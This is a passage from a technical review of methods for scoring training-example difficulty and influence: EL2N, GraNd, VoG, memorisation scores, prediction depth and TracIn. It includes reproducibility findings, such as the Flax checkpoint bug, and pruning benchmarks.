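Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give an error vector of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and a score of about 0.12. Probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) give (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and a score of about 1.07. The maximum is about 1.41, when the network assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong class. The score also depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. With (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) it falls to 0.98, although the cross-entropy loss is the same as for (0.2, 0.7, 0.1).

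The assumptions are only approximately true. Paul and colleagues cite work by Fort and Ganguli in which the average logit gradients of different classes were nearly orthogonal throughout training. In their experiments, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs, and EL2N worked better for choosing which examples to prune.

EL2N also takes less compute than GraNd, because it needs only the network's predictions, not per-example gradients. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, estimate that GraNd takes twice as much compute to select a subset, since they count an extra forward and backward pass through the data for every epoch before scoring. For either score, most of the compute can go to training several networks. Training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs in total, as many as one full CIFAR-10 run in Paul and colleagues' experiments.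 They found that EL2N works equally well with networks left over from a search for good training settings, in which case it takes almost no extra compute.

### The pruning experiments

Paul and colleagues compared their scores with a count of forgetting events, which Toneva and colleagues introduced in 2018. A forgetting event occurs when a network that classified a training example correctly gets it wrong the next time. An image classified right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events. Examples that the network never classifies correctly usually get an infinite score (Freese and Theunissen, *Data Pruning*, 2026). Counting these events takes a long stretch of training. In Toneva and colleagues' 200-epoch example, the ranking stabilised only after about 75 epochs.

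Paul and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a set of 180,000 training images in ten classes. They averaged each score over ten runs, deleted the lowest-scoring images, and trained new networks from scratch on the rest. With EL2N scores computed a few epochs into training, deleting half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved test accuracy. Deleting a quarter of CIFAR-100 caused no loss of accuracy with EL2N and a drop of 1 per cent with averaged gradient norms. Scores from a single network worked less well than these averages.

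These experiments didn't save training time. Paul and colleagues kept the number of weight updates the same for every subset, so a network trained on half of CIFAR-10 saw each image about 400 times instead of 200. The result shows that a network can reach full accuracy with half of the images, but not that it can do so in half the time.

The most difficult images were not the most useful for training. Paul and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N and trained networks on different blocks of the ranking, each containing 40 per cent of the images. Accuracy rose as the blocks moved towards harder images, but the best block left out the 500 or so with the highest scores. When they randomised 10 per cent of the labels, the best block left out more. This makes sense, because if a network confidently recognises a cat in an image labelled "dog", its error on that image is close to the maximum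 of 1.41. With clean labels and half of the data kept, leaving out the highest-scoring images no longer helped.

They suggest choosing the block with a validation set, since high-scoring images can also be valuable. For example, the network may have to memorise a photo that is the only one of its kind to recognise similar photos later.

### The result at initialisation

The original 2021 version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Paul and colleagues trained networks on only the images with the longest gradients at random initialisation, and reported test accuracy "significantly better than random", in some cases close to that of training on all the data. This was surprising because an untrained network has no information about which images are typical of their class, and the paper's reviewers were sceptical.

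During a talk by the senior author, Andreas Kirsch suggested that the score at initialisation might be correlated with the input norm, the square root of the sum of an image's squared pixel values. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, shows why this could happen using a linear softmax classifier. The gradient for the weights of class $j$ is $(p_j - y_j)\,x$, so the squared length over all classes is

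$$\lVert g(x,y)\rVert_2^2 = \sum_{j} (p_j - y_j)^2\;\lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

Taking the square root and averaging over random starting weights gives

$$\mathrm{GraNd}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - y\rVert_2 \cdot \lVert x\rVert_2$$

Before training, the probabilities are roughly equal across the $C$ classes, so the error is about $\sqrt{1 - 1/C}$, or 0.95 for ten classes, whatever the image or its label. Only the input norm differs between images, so GraNd ranks them by the size of their pixel values, and EL2N can't rank them. The two scores can also diverge later in training, because the logit gradients of a linear classifier are exactly orthogonal but their length is the input norm, which varies from image to image.

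Kirsch found the same pattern in deep networks, where GraNd at initialisation correlated strongly with the input norm across three CIFAR-10 implementations. He then repeated the pruning experiments with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate implementation that trains in 12 epochs. In both cases, neither GraNd at initialisation nor the input norm beat random pruning, and in the 12-epoch implementation GraNd at initialisation did worse than random pruning. GraNd from epoch 20, however, performed much as the 2021 paper had reported for GraNd at initialisation.

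The error came from Flax, the software library that Paul and colleagues used to train and reload their networks. Its loading function accepted a step number and loaded the latest checkpoint if the user left the number out. The function checked for a number with the Python condition `if step:`, which treats 0 as a missing value. When Paul and colleagues asked for the weights at step 0, they got the latest checkpoint, so their "initialisation" scores came from networks that had already been trained.

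The Flax developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and didn't rerun their experiments with a newer version. Kirsch couldn't run the old version on his graphics card, but Paul and colleagues ran it on a cloud machine and reproduced the original results. Kirsch then found the bug and told them. They have since posted a corrected paper that supersedes the published one and reports that GraNd performs poorly at initialisation. They missed one phrase in the discussion, which still says that pruning works "sometimes even at initialization".

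Kirsch confirmed the rest of the CIFAR-10 pruning result. He reproduced the EL2N results at epoch 20 and found that GraNd also ranked examples usefully at that epoch. However, his formula for EL2N squares the norm before averaging, which can change the order of examples whose errors vary between runs. For example, an image with error norms of 0.6 and 0.6 in two runs ranks above one with 0.1 and 1.0 if you average the norms, but below it if you average their squares.

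### Why keeping only the hardest examples fails

Both scores fail when only a small part of the dataset remains. Paul and colleagues saw a sharp drop in accuracy and suggested that the hardest examples cover too little of the data. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, provide evidence for this. When they kept the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores after one epoch, accuracy was 14.98 per cent, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52 per cent. Scoring at epoch 20 instead raised accuracy to 32.13 per cent, still almost 30 points below random selection.

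Liu and Han also ranked ImageNet images by their distance from the centre of their class, using features from a separate pretrained network. When they used EL2N to select 5 per cent of the dataset, 48 per cent of the selected images came from the outermost fifth of each class, compared with 20 per cent in an even sample. They had kept the same share of every class, so the problem was a shortage of ordinary images within each class rather than the loss of whole classes.

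Another problem is that the value of an example depends on which others remain. Freese and Theunissen pruned CIFAR-10, MNIST and a synthetic dataset in steps until almost nothing was left. After they removed 40 per cent of CIFAR-10, EL2N and forgetting events gave about two points more accuracy than random pruning. When little data remained, random pruning was better than both, and keeping the easiest examples was better than keeping the hardest. They think this is because an easy example is redundant only while similar ones remain. Either of the two photos of a rare cat breed, for example, is dispensable, but deleting both does damage. A score computed once on the full dataset doesn't change as similar examples are removed.

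### Combining difficulty with uncertainty

Some newer methods look at whether the prediction for an example is still changing, as well as how wrong it is. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, multiply the two in a score called DUAL. They record the probability of the labelled class over a window of ten epochs and calculate its mean $\bar{p}_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$:

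$$\mathrm{DUAL}_k = (1 - \bar{p}_k)\, s_k$$

The final score is the average over all windows. For simplicity, suppose a window covers three epochs and the probability for one image rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the image scores 0.12 for that window. An image whose probability stays at 0.05 scores zero, although EL2N would rank it near the top. Images with wrong labels often have probabilities that stay low like this early in training.

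DUAL needs only one network trained for 30 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. But used alone, it also fails under heavy pruning, with 54.95 per cent accuracy after removing 90 per cent of CIFAR-10. Cho and colleagues therefore choose which examples to keep at random, with probabilities that depend on both the DUAL score and the mean prediction. The more data they remove, the more they favour easy examples. They call this Beta sampling because it uses the beta distribution.

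The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Training on all the data gave 95.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 78.9 on CIFAR-100 and 73.1 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and share removed | Random | EL2N | Forgetting events | DUAL with Beta sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 93.2 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 83.7 | 38.7 | 46.6 | 87.1 |
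| CIFAR-100, 30% | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 71.7 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet, 30% | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet, 90% | 52.3 | 12.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 |

EL2N matches the newer method when half of CIFAR-10 is removed, the setting that Paul and colleagues made well known. It does worse than random pruning when half of CIFAR-100 is removed, and it has no advantage on ImageNet even when 30 per cent is removed.

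Much of the difference comes from how examples are chosen after scoring. When Cho and colleagues combined EL2N with Beta sampling, its accuracy at 90 per cent pruning rose from 38.7 to 87.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.9 to 54.0 on CIFAR-100, within a point of DUAL on both. Beta sampling without any importance score gave 83.3 and 51.8. EL2N added about two to four points to this, and it failed without sampling mostly because only the top-ranked examples were kept.

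Another remedy is to divide the ranking into bands and take the same number of examples from each. *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) reports results for EL2N with and without this sampling. With 75 per cent of CIFAR-100 removed, accuracy was 31.2 per cent for EL2N alone, 65.8 per cent with bands and 61.7 per cent for random pruning. With almost 94 per cent removed, the banded version was less accurate than random pruning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

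The uncertainty term is most useful when labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100, which reduced accuracy on the full dataset to 65.3 per cent. After they removed 30 per cent of the images, accuracy was 59.9 per cent with EL2N, 61.8 with random pruning and 75.4 with DUAL alone. EL2N did worse than random pruning because it kept mislabelled images and removed easy, correctly labelled ones.

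Freese and Theunissen had good results with a simpler fix: reversing the ranking to delete the examples with the highest scores first. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with strong label noise, reversed EL2N did about as well as a ranking that removed the known wrong labels first. But choosing this order requires knowing beforehand that the labels are very noisy, because on clean data it starts by deleting hard examples that may be useful.

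### Whether gradient norms still compete

Pruning is meant to save computation, so a fair comparison has to include scoring time. Liu and Han gave each method the same total time on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, at eight time budgets per dataset. Random subsets or training on the full dataset won all 16 comparisons. GraNd came closest on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 351 seconds, reaching 90.8 per cent accuracy. Training on all the data for 20 epochs gave 91.0 per cent and would have fitted into 132 seconds.

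The gap was larger on ImageNet. Choosing half of the images with EL2N took about nine hours and training on them took another eight, for an accuracy of 61.3 per cent. Training on the full dataset for the same 17 hours, or 44 epochs, gave 66.2 per cent. Liu and Han used ten scoring networks for each dataset, so a version with fewer networks might do better. They also didn't test DUAL, which according to Cho and colleagues reduces the total time on CIFAR-10 by 35.5 per cent without losing accuracy. But that reduction is relative to a full 200-epoch run, and the strongest competitor in Liu and Han's experiments was often a shorter run on all the data.

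Gradients can still be useful for pruning if a method uses their direction as well as their length. In *GLOBE*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) choose images whose gradients together resemble those of the whole dataset at several checkpoints. They compared their method with 14 others on six image datasets, averaging over five network architectures. With 10 per cent of the data kept, GraNd had the lowest accuracy on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 44.7 per cent, compared with 86.6 for GLOBE.

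This fits the weakness in the lemma, since ranking by gradient norm can fill a subset with gradients that cancel or repeat each other. But GLOBE also balances the classes and limits redundant choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using gradient direction. Using several checkpoints explains little of it. In a separate test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues got 90.2 per cent accuracy with the full method, 88.5 with gradients from the final checkpoint alone, and 74.3 with random sampling.

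## How stable difficulty rankings are and what they have in common

Two training runs of the same network on the same data can rank an image quite differently. Paul and colleagues averaged GraNd and EL2N over ten runs to reduce this variation, but a VoG score usually comes from the checkpoints of a single run. Before acting on a ranking, it helps to know how much it would change in another run and whether a different score would select the same images.

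### Forty runs of one network

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared ten difficulty scores. Six come directly from the network's predictions on the training images: average loss, average accuracy, the margin between the labelled class and the highest-scoring other class, the number of forgetting events, when the network learns an image for good, and EL2N at epoch 20. The other four are GraNd at epoch 20, VoG, and two scores published earlier by Carlini and colleagues. One measures how much the networks in an ensemble agree about an image. The other, holdout retraining, measures how much a trained network's output changes after further training on data without the image.

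Kwok and colleagues ranked images by each score averaged over five runs, then compared this ranking with one from another five runs. Depending on the score, the median image moved by 3 to 10 per cent of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The 95th percentile of these moves was 10 to 40 per cent of the dataset. The median image would move by about 29 per cent between two unrelated rankings, so the scores contain real information, but five runs are too few to give an image a stable rank.

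Dividing the images into a hard half and an easy half is cruder, but it had the same problem. The two averages put 5 to 20 per cent of the images in different halves, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. Someone who deletes the easy half of CIFAR-10 based on five scoring runs would therefore make a different decision about 2,500 to 10,000 images based on five different runs.

The scores of hard images generally varied more between runs, but easy images also changed rank because their scores are close together. For example, if a thousand easy images have EL2N scores spread evenly between 0.010 and 0.012, a change of 0.001 moves an image by about 500 places. Among a thousand hard images spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, moving an image that far takes a change of about 0.1.

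Kwok and colleagues warn against using these figures to choose the most stable score, because GraNd and EL2N use a single epoch and most of the others cover the whole run. Seedat and colleagues did compare stability in their benchmark, using the Spearman correlation between repeated runs. The correlation was highest for scores that track the network's outputs during training (probabilities, margins or losses) and for a score based on an image's distance from the centre of its class. The gradient-based scores, VoG and GraNd, were not among the most stable.

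All of this variation comes from training, because an image classifier always gives the same output for the same image at the same checkpoint. Language models that generate answers by random sampling add another source of noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels for reinforcement learning, which depend on a model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, two evaluations of the same checkpoint disagreed about 81 per cent as much as separately trained models did. With 128 answers the figure was about 74 per cent, though this came from a single pair of models. In that setting, sampling more answers may help as much as training more models.

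### The stability tests for VoG

Agarwal and colleagues describe the VoG ranking as stable. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from ten random initialisations and calculated the standard deviation of each training image's score across the ten. These standard deviations averaged $3.81 \times 10^{-9}$, which they call negligible.

The effect of this deviation on the ranking depends on how far apart the images' scores are. If the scores span one millionth, a deviation of this size barely affects the order. If most images lie within $10^{-8}$ of each other, it could reorder much of the list. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the spread for this test. The stability figure can hardly be on the same scale as the scores in their shuffled-label experiment, which averaged more than 0.5. On that scale, the ten networks' scores would have to match more closely than the 32-bit numbers normally used in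 training can express, since those are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just above 0.5. The figure probably refers to raw scores, which can be very small.

Their other figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. On CIFAR-100, the average deviation across initialisations was $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$, about 2,500 times the CIFAR-10 figure. For five CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch sizes from 128 to 640, the average deviation was $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$, about 5,000 times the CIFAR-10 figure for different initialisations. Either batch size affects VoG enormously, or the two tests used different scales. A Spearman correlation between the rankings would have avoided the problem.

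Five CIFAR-10 networks produced similar error curves, which shows that the relation between VoG and error is repeatable. Individual images could still move thousands of places in the ranking from one network to another, because each point on a curve averages over many images. For example, if the top tenth contains 1,000 test images in each of two runs, and each network misclassifies 200 of its own 1,000, the curves agree at that point even if the two groups have no image in common.

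### One component behind most of the scores

Individual images move around in the rankings, but the different scores agree fairly well once enough runs are averaged. With 40 runs, every pair of scores that Kwok and colleagues compared had a Spearman correlation above 0.6. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between images. This first component accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation and gave almost equal weight to every score. They interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

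The first component's 85 per cent share of the variance depends partly on the choice of scores. If eight of ten scores were identical and the other two unrelated to everything, the first component would account for 80 per cent. Six of the scores here are different summaries of the same predictions, so a high figure was likely. GraNd and VoG have quite different formulas but load on the component about as heavily as the rest, which is more informative than the 85 per cent.

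VoG also has a direction of its own, as do forgetting events and the two scores from Carlini and colleagues, and together these directions account for about 10 per cent of the variation. Averaging over 40 runs removes most of the random noise, so VoG's direction is probably a real difference. This makes sense because VoG measures changes in the slope of a logit instead of prediction error. It is unclear whether the extra information helps with finding bad labels or choosing data.

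Scores designed for different purposes reach correlations of 0.6, so a correlation of 0.7 between a new score and one that takes far more compute is unremarkable, though researchers often recommend scores on that basis. Combining scores didn't make the ranking more stable. When Kwok and colleagues ranked images by the first component, the ranking varied between sets of runs about as much as single-score rankings did on average.

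GraNd and EL2N scores agreed more closely within a single run than when averaged across runs. If a network happens to learn an image late in one run, the image's gradient and prediction error are both large at epoch 20. Comparing the two scores on the same network therefore overstates how well either one predicts an image's average difficulty.

### The memorisation score

A network may find an image difficult because the other images don't support its label. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure this directly. Their memorisation score for an example $z = (x, y)$ in a training set $S$ is

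$$\mathrm{mem}(z) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x) = y] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S \setminus z}[h(x) = y]$$

where $h$ is a trained network and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. This is the leave-one-out effect of an example on itself, measured in accuracy instead of loss. If networks always classify a typical cat correctly after training on it, and do so 98 per cent of the time without it, its score is 0.02. A cat labelled "dog" scores close to 1 if the network fits the label only when that photo is in the training set. A photo too blurred for the network to learn either way scores 0, although it is hard by most other measures.

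Estimating the score separately for each of 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 per cent of the examples. Their error bound implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. When they repeated the procedure with separate networks, they found largely the same memorised images. This is much more stable than the five-run rankings, but it took thousands of networks.

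On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent scored at least 0.3. Removing these ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 per cent, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 per cent. The high-scoring images were a mix of mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual images, and at least some of the unusual ones were useful.

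Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image strongly improved accuracy on a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on those test images from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, and the 888 images accounted for nearly all of the drop. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, and in the pairs with the strongest effects they were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series.

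*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. Since networks fit most training images, the first probability is usually close to 1, and the score depends mainly on whether the network can classify the image without having seen it. The paper instead measures how well a network can predict random labels, which it can't work out from other images. This is a fair objection to the word "memorisation", but the same dependence on classifying unseen images makes the score a reasonable measure of difficulty.

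However, the score handles duplicates poorly. For the two near-identical photos of a rare cat breed, the exact score is near zero. When each network is trained on a 70 per cent subset, about 70 per cent of the networks trained without one photo are still trained on the other, so the estimate rises to roughly 0.3. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) suggests that the score may also miss duplicated images with conflicting labels, because Feldman and Zhang did not train their networks until they had memorised everything.

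### Cheaper estimates of memorisation

Learning time is among the best substitutes for memorisation estimates that need little compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between the c-score and the number of epochs in one training run in which the network classifies an example correctly. The c-score is the probability of classifying an example correctly when it is left out of training. According to Feldman and Zhang, it typically equals one minus their memorisation estimate, so the epoch count should correlate with memorisation about as strongly, but negatively.

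Another substitute adds up an example's loss over all epochs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses this cumulative sample loss because earlier work proved that it bounds the memorisation score. A low total therefore rules out strong memorisation, but a high total can also come from an example that the network never learns, such as the blurred photo, whose memorisation score is zero.

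The 2023 curvature paper measures how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change. For networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, it reports that curvature has a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These values are weaker evidence of agreement than equally high correlations would be, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages. Two unrelated lists of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Memorisation scores are less evenly distributed, so their baseline is different, but it is still well above zero.

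The evidence for gradient scores is less direct. In Kwok and colleagues' comparison, GraNd and VoG correlate above 0.6 with holdout retraining. Of the scores they compare, holdout retraining comes closest to removing an example, but it starts from a network that has already seen that example. In *SoK*, a review of work on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) conclude that gradient norms and VoG often correlate with memorisation but don't measure it. They recommend retraining where there is enough compute. Li and colleagues print a formula for VoG that uses parameter gradients instead of input gradients, so implementing it gives a different score from VoG.

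Feldman and Zhang found that they could not estimate memorisation scores by retraining only the last layer of a network that had already learned from all the data. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images close to others with the same label, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer made little difference.

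A measure can also work for a whole model but not for single images. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that sometimes reproduce their training data. Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copied outputs. But once memorisation was heavy, an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

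### How difficulty depends on the architecture

Kwok and colleagues also trained wider and deeper ResNets and several versions of VGG, an older type of convolutional network. For each image, they tested whether its average score differed between two architectures by more than the variation between runs would explain. The approach comes from genetics, where researchers test many genes one at a time for a link to a disease.

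Many images had scores that differed significantly between architectures. Kwok and colleagues took the eight images whose scores were most sensitive to architecture and trained a logistic regression model to identify the architecture from those scores. For most of the difficulty scores, the model distinguished VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error on 20 held-out runs. Accuracy was lower with eight random images, and no better than guessing with the eight least sensitive. The sensitive images also looked harder, so the top of a ranking, which people are most likely to inspect, may transfer worst to another architecture.

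Feldman and Zhang found more agreement. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 memorised many of the same images as ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, and the differences were closely related to differences in accuracy. The two results are compatible, because averaging over 20 or more runs can reveal shifts in a score that are too small to change most of the ranking. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that memorisation scores also change with the number of classes and training images, so scores from a full dataset may not apply to a pruned one.

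### Telling kinds of hard example apart

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) separates some of the kinds of difficulty that a single ranking combines. It uses a measure called prediction depth, which doesn't require gradients. At each layer, the method finds the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to the given image's and takes their most common class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where this class matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it in all later layers. Images with a small prediction depth tend to be learned early, and the ranking is fairly consistent between runs, especially for similar architectures.

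An image can have one depth when it is in the training set and another when it is held out. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on random 90 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure both, and described the four extremes:

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type of image | Example from the "bird" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another class, or has a wrong label | Birds flying against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
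| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous even with the label | Unclear photos and rare subgroups |

For the 100 images closest to the ostrich type, votes at the fourth layer were 98 per cent accurate, compared with 25 per cent for the full network. Baldock and colleagues present this as a way to improve predictions, but some of the improvement comes from how they chose the images. They chose them partly by their depth in training, where the network has their labels, and a low depth there means early layers already group an image with its own class. Nobody could select new, unlabelled images this way.

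Seedat and colleagues found that mistakes a person might make, such as labelling a car as a truck, were harder to detect than random ones. The score based on distance from the class centre did particularly well on the human-like mistakes. Experiments that shuffle labels at random, including the one for VoG, therefore test an easier problem than the one found in most real datasets.

An image may also be hard because of its background. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a network can learn to rely on the background. Fazla and Hashemi show that removing the backgrounds changes EL2N scores considerably. A common bird in an unusual setting can get a higher score than a rare bird in its usual setting.

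They also prove a version of this for an idealised, very wide network. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images whose background matches the label, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the background and the bird as signals. If

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then early in training the expected loss is below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin flip, for every image with a matching background, and above it for every other image. How distinctive the bird is makes no difference. If 95 per cent of the backgrounds match, the background signal needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 60 per cent it must be five times as strong.

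Fazla and Hashemi therefore train one network to exaggerate the shortcut and a second to learn what the first misses, and add up each network's losses separately. Training an ordinary network on the 10 per cent of Waterbirds chosen this way improved accuracy on the dataset's worst group by 11.33 per cent compared with standard training.

Rare valid examples and mislabelled ones are the hardest to separate. Li and colleagues suggest, following Carlini and colleagues, that different networks agree more about rare valid examples than about outliers. This doesn't fit well with Baldock and colleagues' results, in which images from rare subgroups were among those whose predictions depended most on the random seed. Feldman's theory gives a reason to doubt that any score can always separate the two. If a training set contains only one image of a rare type, nothing else in the set shows whether its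 label is right, and a network has to memorise it either way.

### Manipulating the scores

People may also create high-scoring examples on purpose. If buyers in a data market use memorisation scores to set prices, sellers could earn more by raising those scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that a seller can do this without knowing which scoring method the buyer uses. The most effective attack in the paper treats an image as a matrix and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of $1/x$ to matrices. This can magnify small differences between small numbers, just as $1/x$ turns 0.01 into 100 and 0.02 into 50. The altered image is probably so unlike the rest of the data that a network can fit its label only by memorising it.

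The attack worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It also raised substitutes for the memorisation score that need less computation, including loss curvature and measures of learning time. Do and colleagues prove that if a training method is accurate enough, some new examples will always get high scores, unless the method formally limits the effect of any single example, as differential privacy does. But such a limit also makes it harder for the network to learn from a valid photo that is the only one of its kind.

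## TracIn: dividing the change in a test loss among training examples

TracIn measures the influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$, which can be any example whose prediction someone wants to explain. Garima and colleagues (cited in many later papers as Pruthi and colleagues) follow the loss on $z'$ from the random starting weights to the end of training and divide the total fall among the training examples. Turning this idea into a practical formula takes four steps, each with its own assumptions.

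### One example per step

Suppose that SGD uses a single training example $z_t$ at each step. Only that example moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, so it gets all the credit for the change in the test loss. The ideal influence of $z$ adds up these changes over every step that used it:

$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts $wx$ and has the loss $(wx-y)^2/2$. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the test point is $x=1$, $y=2$, so the test loss starts at 2. The model first trains on A = (1, 2). The gradient is $(wx-y)x = -2$, so the weight rises to 0.2 and the test loss falls to 1.62. The influence of A is $2 - 1.62 = 0.38$. The model then trains on B = (1, −1), which has a gradient of 1.2. The weight falls to 0.08 and the test loss rises to 1.8432, so the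 influence of B is −0.2232.

The two influences add up to 0.1568, which is exactly how far the test loss fell over the whole run. This always works, because each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last losses remain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) compares this lemma to Integrated Gradients, which divides a prediction's total change from a baseline among the input features.

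The lemma guarantees that the shares add up to the total change in test loss, but each share can depend on the order of training. If the model trains on B first, on the same data, the influence of A changes from 0.38 to 0.419 and that of B from −0.223 to −0.205.

The definition assumes plain SGD with batches of one example. With momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones, a step would also contain the gradients of earlier examples. Applying the definition also requires choosing the test examples before training starts or saving the weights after every step.

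### The first-order approximation

The next step replaces the exact change in loss with a straight-line estimate. If a step is small, the test loss changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. Under SGD, that change is $-\eta_t \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z_t)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$.

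For A, the estimate is 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.40, compared with an exact value of 0.38. For B, it is 0.1 × (−1.8) × 1.2 = −0.216, compared with −0.2232. Each estimate is within about 5 per cent of the exact value, but their sum, 0.184, is 17 per cent above the actual fall. The test loss curves upwards, so a straight-line estimate overstates every fall and understates every rise. The percentage error is larger for the sum because the two errors add up while the influences partly cancel.

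Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on their MNIST network. For 100 random test images and every training step, they compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the estimate tracks the actual change in a single step. But a Pearson correlation doesn't change if every estimate is too large by the same factor, and the biggest changes in loss can dominate it. The check also covers only the total effect of each batch, because there is no exact value for each example's share of that effect.

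In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) measured the error of the first-order estimate on GPT-2, a small language model. The relative error was generally below 10 per cent, and including the curvature of the test loss reduced it to below 4 per cent.

The dot product also assumes that the optimiser is SGD. Garima and colleagues note that other optimisers need a different formula. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another.

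### Dividing a step among the examples in a batch

Real training uses minibatches, and we can't tell from the exact change in loss how much each example in the batch contributed. Suppose A and B are in the same batch at $w=0$. Their average gradient is −0.5, so the weight rises to 0.05 and the test loss falls by 0.09875. Dividing this decrease equally would credit each example with about 0.049, although B pushed the weight in the wrong direction. Hammoudeh and Lowd reject equal division for this reason.

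The first-order estimate avoids the problem because the batch gradient is an average, so the estimate is already a sum with one term per example:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z)$$

In the example, A gets 0.2 and B gets −0.1. Their sum of 0.1 is close to the actual fall.

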